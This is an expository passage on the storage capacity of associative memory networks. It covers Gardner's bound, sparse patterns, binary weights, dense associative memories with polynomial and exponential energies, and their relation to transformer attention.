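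The fraction of the 2^P assignments that a perceptron with N inputs can achieve equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than N heads. This is exactly one half at P = 2N. With 1,000 inputs, a perceptron can achieve about 99% of the assignments for 1,900 patterns, but only 1.5% for 2,100. The drop becomes sharper as N grows, and in the limit the capacity is 2 patterns per input.

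The limit is the same even though a memory needs all N of its neurons to succeed at once. With 1,000 neurons and 1,800 patterns, each neuron has about a one in a million chance of failing, so the chance that any of them fails is about one in a thousand. The limit would drop to P = N if each neuron had to be able to learn every possible assignment, not just a typical one.

### Why Gardner averaged the logarithm

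Cover's count doesn't include a margin, and it treats all output assignments alike, so we can't use it for sparse patterns. We can use the Gardner volume V, but it depends on the random patterns, so we have to decide how to average it.

The mean of V doesn't reveal the storage limit. At zero margin, any given weight vector satisfies each condition with probability one half, so the mean is 2^−P at every load, even above P = 2N, where almost every set of patterns has V = 0. The few sets with nonzero V keep the mean above zero. (ln V)/N describes the typical case because it takes nearly the same value for almost all sets of patterns. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved this in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* after imposing a lower cutoff on the logarithm, since V can be exactly zero, for example when two patterns differ only at the neuron in question.

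Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, which is where the replica method comes in. It starts from the identity

⟨ln V⟩ = lim (⟨Vⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets denote an average over the patterns. For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the chance that n weight vectors, picked independently from the sphere, all store the same patterns. We can average this over the patterns first. They are independent, so each contributes the same factor, and that factor depends on the n weight vectors only through their overlaps with one another. The final step is to treat n as a continuous number and let it go to zero, which has no general mathematical justification.

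Gardner also assumed that every pair of solutions w and w′ has the same overlap,

q = (1/N) Σ wⱼ w′ⱼ.

This assumption is called replica symmetry. At low load, many very different weight vectors work, and q is close to 0. Each added pattern shrinks the permitted region, so the remaining solutions become more alike. When q reaches 1, the region has shrunk to a point and the network is at capacity.

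The calculation leads to the formula

⟨ln V⟩/N = min over q of { (P/N) ⟨ln T((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q))⟩ + q/(2(1 − q)) + ½ ln(1 − q) }.

Here u is a standard normal random number, the average on the right is over u, and T(x) is the chance that such a number exceeds x. To find the capacity we only need the behaviour near q = 1. There the argument of T is very large, and ln T(x) is about −x²/2 if x is positive and about 0 if it is negative. Writing [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise (the ReLU function again), the expression in braces becomes approximately

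{1 − (P/N) ⟨[u + κ]₊²⟩} / (2(1 − q)).

If the numerator is positive, this shoots up as q approaches 1, so the minimum lies at a smaller q and some volume is left. If it is negative, the expression falls without limit and the volume has vanished. The capacity is therefore

P/N = 1/⟨[u + κ]₊²⟩.

At a margin of κ = 0, the average is one half and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's result. The capacity falls to 0.96 at a margin of 0.5 and to 0.52 at a margin of 1.

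*Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) reaches the same formula without replicas, by comparing the lengths of two random vectors. The first has P entries of the form [u + κ]₊ and the second has N entries of the form u, where each u is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The patterns fit as long as the first vector is shorter. The second vector's squared length is about N. Each pattern adds to the first vector's squared length the square of the amount by which a random input would fall short of the margin κ. With no margin, half of the patterns add nothing, and the average over all patterns is 1/2.

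Replica symmetry holds here, though it often fails in other problems. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for every load; *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) dates the result to 2002. The proof depends on convexity. If two weight vectors both store the patterns, their average, rescaled to the sphere, also stores them, so the solutions form a single connected region. Mézard rederived the result by adding one pattern and then one weight to a large system. He showed that replica symmetry physically means that, within the region of solutions, different weights are only weakly correlated, and so are the conditions that different patterns impose.

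### The bound for sparse patterns

If the coding level is f, a neuron has to be on in fP patterns and off in the other (1 − f)P. It can choose its threshold freely. Suppose its typical input lies x standard deviations below the threshold. A pattern in which the neuron should be off then costs something only if the random part of the input exceeds x. A pattern in which it should be on requires a push of about x, plus or minus the random part. At zero margin, the average cost per pattern is

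f ⟨[x + u]₊²⟩ + (1 − f) ⟨[u − x]₊²⟩,

and the best x makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first of Gardner's two equations for sparse patterns, and spending the whole budget gives the second:

f ⟨[x + u]₊⟩ = (1 − f) ⟨[u − x]₊⟩

N/P = f ⟨[x + u]₊²⟩ + (1 − f) ⟨[u − x]₊²⟩.

At f = 1/2, they give x = 0 and a capacity of 2, as they should. As f shrinks, x grows. The left side of the first equation is then close to fx, and the right side is close to e^(−x²/2)/(√(2π) x²). Taking logarithms gives x² ≈ 2 ln(1/f), apart from terms that grow more slowly. In the second equation, the patterns in which the neuron is on contribute about fx², while all the others together contribute only about 2f. So

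N/P ≈ 2f ln(1/f), or P/N ≈ 1/(2f ln(1/f)).

The Hebbian rule of Tsodyks and Feigel'man has the same limiting capacity, so no choice of weights can store more in the limit of very sparse patterns. At f = 1/2, however, the rule's capacity is 14 times smaller than the maximum.

The two capacities approach this common limit from opposite sides, and slowly. Solving the two equations numerically, and taking the Hebbian values from the corrected formula for finite f, gives:

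| Coding level f | Upper bound on P/N | Limiting formula | Hebbian rule | Bits per synapse at the bound | Bits per synapse, Hebbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | – | 0.14 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 119 | 72 | 30 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.000001 | 51,000 | 36,000 | 18,000 | 1.1 | 0.38 |

By these figures, the Hebbian capacity at f = 0.01 is about a fifth of the bound, whereas Feng and Brunel found a third. Either way, "asymptotically optimal" refers to a limit that no real network gets near.

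The last two columns also show that the optimum falls to the Hebbian rule's value as patterns become sparse. The best possible weights hold 2 bits per synapse for balanced patterns but only 0.72 in the sparse limit. Sparse patterns let a network store more items but reduce the total information an ideal learning rule could put into its weights.

For balanced patterns, the factor of 14 understates the difference, because the figure of 0.138 allows a small fraction of neurons to be wrong and Gardner's bound allows none. If every pattern must be recalled exactly, the Hebbian rule can store about 270 patterns in a network of 10,000 neurons, while the best weights can store nearly 20,000. Some of the gap comes from feedback. *Efficiency of Local Learning Rules in Threshold-Linear Associative Networks* (Schönsberg, Roudi and Treves, 2022) notes that in a binary network with very few random connections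 per neuron, the Hebbian rule is only a factor of about 3 below the bound, although recall at that limit is barely better than chance.

The weights that reach the bound are not hard to find in principle. Mézard points out that good algorithms for this already existed, going back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule of 1962. That rule changes a neuron's weights only when the neuron's output is wrong. Unlike a Hebbian rule, it has to compare the actual output with the desired one and go through the patterns many times.

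### Sparse outputs matter, sparse inputs don't

In an associative memory, every neuron's output is also an input to the others, so inputs and outputs have the same coding level. A single perceptron's inputs and output can have different levels, so we can ask which of the two raises the capacity.

Berg and Engel (1997), in *The cell spectrum of perceptrons with biased patterns*, studied this limit for a perceptron whose inputs and outputs are +1 or −1, with separately adjustable biases. The capacity rises with the output bias. Any nonzero input bias gives the same capacity, and if the outputs are balanced, biasing the inputs doesn't increase it. At a load of 2, the typical region of solutions has vanished for balanced outputs, but it still has a finite size when one of the two output values occurs in only one pattern in eight.

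The input bias can't be zero because their perceptron has no threshold. If the inputs are biased towards +1, a small shift in all the weights moves every summed input by the same amount and so acts as a threshold. With a stronger bias, a smaller shift is enough. With unbiased inputs, the shift has no effect, and the perceptron can't produce mostly-off outputs for typical inputs. A neuron with an adjustable threshold would not have this problem.

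The budget explains the result because the coding level enters the two equations only as the proportion of patterns in which the neuron must be on. Each of these patterns uses about x² + 1 of the budget, and sparsity makes them rare. The patterns in which the neuron must be off use almost none of it once the threshold is high enough. This is a limit on the number of patterns that a neuron can classify, which differs from the number of features that a layer can represent.

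### Weights of one bit

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, a neuron has 2^N possible weight vectors. Each balanced pattern rules out about half of those that remain. After N patterns, we expect about one to be left, so the capacity can't be more than 1.

The replica-symmetric calculation gives a capacity that exceeds this limit. According to an appendix in Feng and Brunel, the result is 2/π times the bound for continuous weights, or 1.27 at f = 1/2. Replica symmetry fails because the permitted weight vectors are isolated corners of a cube, and the average of two corners is usually not a corner. In 1989 Mézard still described the capacity as unknown. Werner Krauth and Mézard then obtained a value of 0.83, and Hanoch Gutfreund and Yaakov Stein extended the calculation to all coding levels in 1990. They take the capacity to be the load at which the logarithm of the typical number of solutions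 reaches zero, since above that load fewer than one solution is left. Altschuler and Tikhomirov call finding the exact value a long-standing problem and give the constant as about 0.833.

Feng and Brunel's comparison of the Hebbian rules with the bounds is as follows:

| Patterns and weights | Hebbian rule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, continuous weights | 0.14 | 2 |
| Balanced, one-bit weights | 0.10 | 0.83 |
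| Sparse limit, continuous weights | 1/(2f ln(1/f)) | 1/(2f ln(1/f)) |
| Sparse limit, one-bit weights | 1/(πf ln(1/f)) | 1/(πf ln(1/f)) |

The last entry combines two results. Gutfreund and Stein showed that the bound for one-bit weights is at most 1/(πf ln(1/f)). Feng and Brunel's clipped Hebbian rule reaches this value in the sparse limit, so the bound equals it there.

In that limit, a one-bit weight holds at most 1/(π ln 2), or about 0.46 bits. The Willshaw network stores more, 0.69 bits per one-bit weight, because the bound doesn't apply to it. The bound holds when f stays fixed as N goes to infinity, so that each neuron's input comes from many active neurons and follows a bell curve. The Willshaw network has only about log₂ N active neurons, and the 0.69-bit figure allows some false activations.

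### When recall need not be exact

Gardner's bound assumes that every stored pattern is recalled perfectly. *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors* (2013) examines the capacity of the same perceptron when a fraction of the patterns may fail. Gardner and Bernard Derrida had formulated this harder problem as finding the weights that violate the fewest conditions, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi mention that rigorous results existed only at small loads.

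Storing patterns exactly is much harder when neurons have graded activity. Schönsberg and colleagues calculated the Gardner bound for threshold-linear neurons, which respond like a ReLU. A neuron that is silent in a pattern still only needs an input below its threshold, but an active one needs exactly the right input. In the calculation, the term for an active neuron changes from [x + u]₊² to (x + u)², because an input that is too high is now as bad as one that is too low. When the neurons' gain is high, this lowers the bound at f = 1/2 from 2 to about 1.4. If every neuron is active in every pattern, the bound is 1, since each pattern then adds one equation for N unknown weights. For sparse patterns the change hardly matters, and the bound again follows 1/(2f ln(1/f)).

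They then compared this bound with the Hebbian capacity of a network with very few connections per neuron. The Hebbian capacity stayed below the bound at every coding level for patterns with two activity levels, but exceeded it for patterns with four levels once they were sparse enough.

The Hebbian network exceeds the bound by recalling simpler versions of the patterns it stored. Near capacity, its threshold has to be high enough to silence most of the neurons with intermediate activity, so the recalled pattern is sparser than the original. If we plot capacity against the sparseness of the recalled patterns instead, the Hebbian rule falls below the bound again. The bound is still correct for recalling the stored patterns in full, which is a harder task than the one the Hebbian network performs. Schönsberg and colleagues suggest that such a reduced memory might serve as a pointer that identifies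 the full pattern without containing all of it.

They also used firing rates recorded from nine neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain. With these activity distributions, the Hebbian rule would reach about 50% to 80% of the bound, and the recalled patterns would be two to three times sparser than the stored ones. The gap of 14 is therefore a poor estimate of how far Hebbian learning falls below the optimum when activity is graded.

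### Fixed points that don't attract

If a pattern satisfies Gardner's conditions, a network that starts exactly in that pattern stays there. A memory also has to return to the pattern from nearby states. For binary neurons, a positive margin provides some protection against disturbances, but it reduces capacity by the amount calculated above. A network of graded neurons can drift away from a fixed point after an arbitrarily small disturbance.

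Cohen and Lengyel (2025), in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, studied this for neurons whose firing rates vary continuously and never reach zero. They found the smallest weights that make every pattern a fixed point, and tested whether small disturbances around each pattern grow or die out. As with the threshold-linear neurons, the patterns can be fixed points up to a load of 1. But as the load rises past a lower critical value, nearly all of them go from stable to unstable.

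One reason is that the weights have to grow as the load rises. Their mean square contains the factor (P/N)/(1 − P/N), which becomes infinite at a load of 1, and large weights amplify disturbances. Stability also depends on how each neuron's rate varies with its input. Suppose the rate is the input raised to the power n, with no threshold. A 1% rise in all the rates then raises all the inputs by 1%, which in turn raises the rates by about n%. For n above 1, the disturbance grows, so every stored pattern is unstable at any load. Cohen and Lengyel found substantial stability only for responses close to linear. Patterns with a few large rates and many small ones allowed more stable memories. Simulations with truly sparse patterns showed the same all-or-none behaviour.

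### Choosing which inputs to use

The capacity of 2 is also a limit per available input, and a network with fewer connections can store more patterns per connection. Suppose that a neuron can use only a fraction ρ of its N possible inputs. If these inputs are picked at random, the neuron is a smaller perceptron with a capacity of 2ρN patterns. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, studied the capacity when the inputs are instead chosen to best suit the patterns being stored.

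There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose a subset of 50 inputs from 100. Typical subsets all work below a load of 2ρ. Above that load, typical subsets fail, but exponentially many unusual ones still work, so the capacity is higher than 2ρ. Xu and colleagues used the replica method to calculate how much higher, but their curve is an approximation because replica symmetry breaks down above 2ρ.

Searching all the subsets is impractical, so they tested the prediction with a greedy algorithm that adds one input at a time. In networks with 64, 128 and 256 inputs, averaged over 1,000 trials each, it separated more than 2ρN patterns, though fewer than the theory predicts for the best subset. Gardner's bound still applies, because a weight vector with many zeros is still one of the vectors on her sphere, so the total can't exceed 2N. But both the choice of connections and the values of the weights store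 information, so a count of patterns per connection has to account for the choice too.

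## How much do higher-order energies add?

Gardner's bound of two balanced patterns per neuron holds for every choice of weights, but only if each neuron adds up weighted inputs from single neurons. A network can exceed the bound if its neurons respond to combinations of other neurons. Several physicists, including Gardner, studied such networks in the 1980s. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) brought the idea into machine learning.

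They changed the energy. Write M(μ) = Σ ξⱼ(μ)sⱼ for the sum that gives the overlap m(μ) when divided by N. With Hebbian weights, Hopfield's energy is then −Σ M(μ)² over the patterns, apart from constants. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with another function F:

E = −Σ F(M(μ)), summed over the patterns μ.

If F grows faster than a square, the network is a dense associative memory. The simplest choice is F(x) = xⁿ, where n is the order of the energy, and n = 2 gives the Hopfield network. Each update sets a neuron to whichever of its two states gives the lower energy.

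Their smallest example stores four patterns in three neurons: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1). In each, the third neuron is on exactly when the first two differ. At a stored pattern, M is 3 for that pattern and −1 for the other three. At any of the four other states, M is −3 for one pattern and +1 for three. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so at order 2 all eight states have the same energy and the network stores nothing. The cubes add up to 24 in the first case and −24 in the second, so at order 3 the stored patterns have energy −24 and all other states have energy +24.

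The network now has more stored patterns than neurons, and it fills in the third neuron correctly when given the first two. But it can't correct errors. Each of the other four states is one neuron away from three stored patterns, so a damaged cue doesn't determine which of them to recall.

### Capacity as a power of N

The signal-and-crosstalk calculation for balanced patterns shows what happens in large networks. Suppose the network is in pattern 1, so that M(1) = N. Flipping one neuron lowers M(1) to N − 2, which raises the energy by

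Nⁿ − (N − 2)ⁿ ≈ 2n Nⁿ⁻¹.

This is the signal that holds the neuron in place. The flip also changes every other M(μ) by 2, up or down at random, and so changes that pattern's term in the energy by about 2n M(μ)ⁿ⁻¹. M(μ) follows a bell curve with variance N, so the mean square of M(μ)ⁿ⁻¹ is (2n − 3)!! Nⁿ⁻¹. The double exclamation mark stands for the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3, which is 1, 3 and 15 for orders 2, 3 and 4. Adding the variances of all P patterns and dividing by the square of the signal gives

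relative crosstalk variance = (2n − 3)!! P/Nⁿ⁻¹.

At order 2, the variance of the crosstalk relative to the squared signal is P/N, as before. Each further order multiplies the signal by about N but the crosstalk from a typical pattern by only about √N. For a given P, the relative variance therefore falls by a factor of about N, so the network can store about N times as many patterns, up to a constant factor.

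Krotov and Hopfield allowed each neuron a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which gives a capacity of about 0.15 Nⁿ⁻¹/(2n − 3)!! patterns. At order 2 this is close to the familiar 0.138N, but only because of the error rate they chose. The calculation leaves out the feedback that produces the 0.138.

If a given pattern has to be free of errors, the chance of a wrong neuron must be below 1/N, and the capacity becomes

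P ≈ Nⁿ⁻¹/(2(2n − 3)!! ln N).

Requiring all patterns to be exact replaces ln N with ln(NP), as at order 2. NP is now roughly Nⁿ, so the capacity falls by a further factor of n. For 1,000 neurons, the three criteria give:

| Order n | 0.5% of neurons wrong | A given pattern exact | All patterns exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 72 | 36 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 10 million | 4.8 million | 1.2 million |

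*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) proved the formula, including its constant, for a given exact pattern in a closely related network, where each neuron adds up products of n − 1 other neurons. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) simulated orders 2, 3 and 4 with the number of patterns set by the formula, and found its coefficient conservative at the simulated network sizes.

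These capacities assume that the network starts exactly in the stored pattern. If the cue has an overlap of m with the pattern, the signal is multiplied by mⁿ⁻¹ while the crosstalk stays the same, so the number of patterns that a single update can handle is multiplied by m²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. A cue with 10% of its neurons flipped has an overlap of 0.8, which reduces the number to 64% at order 2, 41% at order 3 and 26% at order 4. Higher orders still store far more patterns despite this larger proportional loss.

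Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, found that at every order above 2, the state with no overlap with any stored pattern is a local minimum of the free energy, whatever the load. A cue that starts too far from its pattern falls into that minimum, and the region from which recall succeeds shrinks as the order rises. But successful recall becomes more accurate. At the load where the recall state is about to disappear, about 7.5% of the neurons are wrong at order 3, 4% at order 4 and 1% at order 10. The method ignores feedback, so its load thresholds are approximate. For the ordinary Hopfield network, it gives a limit of 0.64 patterns per neuron instead of 0.138.

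The order also affects what a network learns to store. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 adjustable memories to recognise handwritten digits. At orders 2 and 3, the memories didn't look like digits, and the network recognised an image by combining many of them. At high orders, the best-matching memory dominates the energy, so each memory has to be a prototype of a whole digit.

### Exponential energies

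F can grow faster than any power. Demircigil and colleagues took F(x) = eˣ and stored P = e^(αN) random balanced patterns. They proved that for any α below (ln 2)/2, the probability that all the patterns are fixed points approaches 1 as N grows. The network can therefore store nearly 2^(N/2) patterns.

The exponent N/2 corresponds to the point at which some pair of random patterns is likely to be identical. Any given pair is identical with probability 2^(−N), and P patterns form about P²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely at about 2^(N/2) patterns. Long before every possible pattern is in use, the network would also have to distinguish patterns that hardly differ.

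Their theorem also covers damaged cues. If a random fraction ρ of the neurons in a cue is wrong, updating each neuron once restores the pattern as long as

α < I(1 − 2ρ)/2, where I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

A cue with this much damage has an overlap of M = (1 − 2ρ)N with its own pattern. An unrelated pattern matches the cue equally well with probability roughly e^(−N·I(1−2ρ)). Each of the P cues is compared with P patterns, so P² times this probability must be small, which gives the condition.

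The number of patterns can therefore grow as e^(0.35N) with undamaged cues, e^(0.18N) when 10% of the cue's neurons are wrong, and e^(0.065N) when 25% are wrong. For 100 neurons, that is about 10¹⁵, 100 million and 700 patterns, while a Hopfield network of the same size stores 14. Damage reduces the number of patterns here too, but the growth remains exponential as long as fewer than half the neurons are wrong.

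### The softmax update and attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential energy to patterns and states with real-valued entries. They took its logarithm and added a term that keeps the state x from growing without limit:

E = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β ξ(μ)·x) + ½|x|², apart from a constant.

The parameter β sets how sharply the energy favours the best match. Each update replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored patterns,

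x_new = Σ a(μ) ξ(μ), with a(μ) = exp(β ξ(μ)·x)/Σ exp(β ξ(ν)·x).

These weights are given by the softmax function. They are positive, add up to 1, and grow exponentially with the match score. Suppose β is 1 and a million patterns each score 20 less than the best one. Together they receive about 0.2% of the weight, because a million times e^(−20) is 0.002, so one update lands almost exactly on the best-matching pattern. If several patterns are similar, the state can settle at their average, and if no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of all of them.

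The same formula appears in the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture of most language models. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each position in a text. It compares each query with all the keys and returns a softmax-weighted average of the values. If the keys and the values are both the stored patterns and β is one over the square root of their dimension, this computation is one update of the continuous network.

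Dehghani explains the limits of the equivalence. Transformers normally learn separate keys and values, so the output is still a softmax lookup but not necessarily a step that lowers this energy. They also pass their input once through a series of different layers, instead of repeating one update until it converges. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in the models they examined mostly averages over all patterns in the first layers and over subsets in later layers, whereas their capacity theorem concerns the recall of single patterns.

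The theorem guarantees at least √p · c^((N−1)/4) random patterns of equal length in N dimensions, where p is the allowed probability of failure and c depends on β and the length of the patterns. This number grows exponentially with N, but it is small in the paper's two examples. With p = 0.001, it is about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75.

### Exact thresholds

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated where recall actually fails in the continuous network. Suppose there are e^(αN) patterns, with every entry drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the network starts in pattern 1. That pattern contributes about e^(βN) to the sum inside the logarithm. The scalar product of pattern 1 with another pattern has variance N, so each of the others contributes e^(β²N/2) on average, and together they contribute e^((α+β²/2)N).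 Pattern 1 dominates if

α < β − β²/2.

This holds for β up to 1. At larger β, the pattern closest to pattern 1 matters more than the combined effect of the others. Its scalar product with pattern 1 is about N√(2α), compared with N for pattern 1 itself, so pattern 1 dominates if α is below 1/2, and raising β further doesn't raise this limit.

The transition is abrupt because both contributions are exponential in N. Below the threshold, the energy around pattern 1 is a quadratic valley, and one update recovers the pattern. Above it, the other patterns dominate the energy. This is why Lucibello and Mézard could find the exact threshold without following the network's dynamics. Their calculation has no feedback to track, unlike the one that gives 0.138.

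Recalling every pattern is harder than recalling a typical one, because random patterns differ in length and the network can recall a long pattern in place of a short one. Lucibello and Mézard derived a lower bound on α for recalling every pattern, but did not prove an exact value. The bound rises to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, at large β, and their simulations came close to it. If all patterns have the same length, the thresholds for recalling every pattern and a typical one are equal, and at large β they grow without limit as ½ ln β. This is possible because real-valued patterns can be arbitrarily close together and still be distinct, but the region from which the network recalls each pattern shrinks as they get closer.

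If the number of patterns P is only a power of N, the network is far below its capacity and can recover a pattern from a very poor cue. A random cue needs a cosine of only about √(2 ln(P)/N) with its pattern, which is 0.17 for a million patterns in 1,000 dimensions.

Transformers divide the scalar product by the square root of the dimension N. Lucibello and Mézard showed that capacity is then limited to e^(b√N) patterns, where b is β before the division. With b = 1 and 64 dimensions, this is about 3,000 patterns, whereas e^(N/2) would be nearly 10¹⁴. With the usual attention scaling, capacity therefore doesn't grow exponentially in N unless the scores grow in some other way.

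### Higher orders with sparse patterns

Löwe and Vermet combined sparsity with higher-order energies. They considered random patterns with about ln N active neurons and gave a weight to every group of n neurons. The weight is either the number of patterns in which the whole group is active, as in Amari's network, or 1 if there is at least one such pattern and 0 otherwise, as in Willshaw's. A neuron turns on if the sum of its weights with all groups of n − 1 active neurons exceeds a threshold.

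A neuron that belongs to the recalled pattern receives at least 1 from each such group, or about (ln N)ⁿ⁻¹ in total if we count every ordering. The threshold is a fixed fraction of this. For a neuron that doesn't belong, a group contributes only if some other pattern contains all n neurons. One pattern does so with probability (ln N/N)ⁿ, so P patterns produce about P(ln N/N)ⁿ cases per group. To keep false inputs below the threshold, this number must stay below some constant, which gives

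P of order (N/ln N)ⁿ.

For sparse patterns, capacity at order n grows as (N/ln N)ⁿ, which is the square law at order 2. Each further order multiplies the capacity by about N/ln N, compared with about N for balanced patterns, but the exponent for sparse patterns is n instead of n − 1. For 1,000 neurons, (N/ln N)ⁿ is about 21,000 at order 2 and 3 million at order 3. The actual capacities also include a positive constant whose value the theorem doesn't give.

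The order can also grow with the network. With n = κ ln N, for a fixed κ between 0 and 1, Löwe and Vermet proved that the network can store

P = αⁿ⁻¹ (N/ln N)^(κ ln N)

patterns if α is small enough. Since the exponent itself grows with N, this exceeds any fixed power of N. It is still far less than e^(αN), but there are also far fewer sparse patterns to store. The number of ways to choose ln N active neurons out of N is about (N/ln N)^(ln N), apart from factors that are powers of N. When κ is close to 1, the exponent of the capacity is therefore nearly the exponent of the total number of such patterns, and Löwe and Vermet conclude that the result is the natural counterpart of exponential capacity for balanced patterns.

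"Nearly" applies only to the exponents. With κ = ½, the capacity is roughly the square root of the number of possible patterns, just as 2^(N/2) is the square root of 2^N. In a network of 1,000 neurons, about 2 × 10¹⁷ patterns have 7 active neurons, while (N/ln N)⁶ is only 9 × 10¹², and the small constant α reduces it further.

The error criterion is also weaker than the one Demircigil and colleagues used for balanced patterns. As at order 2, the proof shows only that one given pattern is a fixed point, not that all patterns are fixed points at once. Löwe and Vermet don't consider damaged cues.

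Sparsity also does not help equally in every architecture. Löwe and Vermet also studied a network of l blocks with about ln l neurons each, in which every pattern has one active neuron per block. They prove a capacity of order (ln l)ⁿ for this network. With n = 3 and 1,000 blocks of 7 neurons, this is a few hundred patterns for 7,000 neurons.

### The cost in weights

An energy of order n needs a weight for every group of n neurons, or about Nⁿ/n! weights. At N bits per balanced pattern, we can work out how much each weight stores. For 1,000 neurons, with a given pattern exact:

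| Order n | Patterns | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 500,000 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 166 million | 0.145 |
| 4 | 4.8 million | 41 billion | 0.117 |

The large gain in patterns comes almost entirely from having more weights. These figures use Krotov and Hopfield's energy, whose expansion includes groups in which a neuron appears twice. Without such groups, there is less crosstalk, and the figures at orders 3 and 4 rise to about 0.22 and 0.29. The comparison is less favourable for the sparse networks of Löwe and Vermet. A pattern with ln N active neurons has about (ln N)²/ln 2 bits, so at the capacity they prove, the information per weight tends to zero for every fixed order above 2.

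A weight shared by three or more neurons is also hard to build, and most biological synapses connect only two. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, obtained the same energies from pairwise weights by adding a second layer with one hidden neuron per pattern. The weights between hidden neuron μ and the N visible neurons are the entries of pattern μ, so the hidden neuron's input is M(μ). Its output is the derivative of F at M(μ), which returns to the visible neurons through the same weights. With F(x) = xⁿ, the hidden neuron whose pattern matches best has by far the largest output and drives the visible neurons towards that pattern. Applying a softmax across the hidden layer gives the network of Ramsauer and colleagues.

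In this construction, each hidden neuron stores one complete pattern in its weights. The capacity can't exceed the number of hidden neurons, so for order n it is the smaller of that number and about Nⁿ⁻¹. Storing P patterns over N neurons takes NP weights. For 24,000 patterns over 1,000 neurons, that is 24 million weights, about a seventh as many as a network with three-way weights would need.

Krotov and Hopfield make the same point with a counting argument. A network of N neurons has at most N² pairwise connections, each of which can store a few bits. Since an arbitrary pattern takes about N bits to describe, such a network can hold at most on the order of N patterns. Any larger capacity requires more neurons and connections, and in their model each connection holds no more information than before. With exponential energies, the number of hidden neurons needed grows exponentially with N.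 Storing 2^(N/2) patterns over 100 neurons takes about 10¹⁵ hidden neurons, and Lucibello and Mézard point out that evaluating the energy takes an exponential number of operations.

This tradeoff can still be worthwhile when the patterns are short and numerous. Krotov and Hopfield mention an application to immune-system data where a network had to search more than 10,000 sequences, each represented by only 32 numbers.

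### Spreading a memory over several hidden neurons

In the 2020 construction, only one hidden neuron is strongly active after recall, so each can serve only one memory. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) removes this limit by having each hidden neuron output 1 if its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, regardless of the others. Any combination of hidden neurons can therefore be active at once, and a memory is the sum of the weight vectors of its active hidden neurons.

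To see why such a combination is stable, suppose there are H hidden neurons and N visible ones, with random weights. When the visible layer contains the sum of the active weight vectors, each hidden neuron's input is the scaled dot product of that sum with its own weight vector. This is about 1 if the neuron belongs to the combination and about 0 if it doesn't, plus crosstalk from the other active vectors. Since random vectors in N dimensions are nearly perpendicular, the crosstalk has a variance of at most (H + 1)/N. With a threshold of ½, a hidden neuron changes its value only if the crosstalk exceeds ½. This rarely happens if N is much larger than H, so the network has about 2^H stable states with only HN weights.

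With 50 hidden and 5,000 visible neurons, for example, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of at most 0.1. The threshold is then five standard deviations away, and the chance that any hidden neuron changes in a given state is at most about 1 in 50,000. As the network grows, the number of visible neurons needed again depends on whether every state must be stable or only a typical one. In the worst state for a given hidden neuron, the other active hidden neurons are exactly those whose crosstalk pushes it in the wrong direction, and their combined crosstalk is about 0.4H/√N. Keeping this below ½ takes about 0.64H² visible neurons. A typical state is stable with far fewer, since N only has to exceed H by a factor that grows logarithmically.

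The stable states also differ from stored patterns in the usual sense. Each is a sum of the H weight vectors, so choosing those vectors fixes all 2^H states. The counting argument still limits the network to storing on the order of H arbitrary patterns. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues divide 2^H by the number of weights and compare the result with the earlier construction, but that earlier network could store arbitrary patterns. Dehghani makes the general point that an exponential number of stable states doesn't mean a network has recorded an exponential amount of arbitrary data.

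Real images share parts, so approximate storage may be enough. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues trained the weights to reproduce 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons. The trained network had 57,913 distinct stable states for these images, whereas the earlier designs could store at most 50 with the same number of hidden neurons. A classifier correctly identified 98% of the recalled digits, compared with 99% of the originals.

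A network with 3,072 visible and 500 hidden neurons was tested on 50,000 small colour photographs. Nearly every image had its own stable state, but a classifier identified only 56% of the recalled images, compared with 88% of the originals. Each recalled image is determined by 500 binary values, and much of the detail is lost.

The network also has stable states close to images it was never trained on. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues regard this as generalization, and it is useful for recognising new digits. But it means that a stable state near a cue is no evidence that the network stored that image. The same is true of the overloaded sparse networks of Gripon and colleagues.

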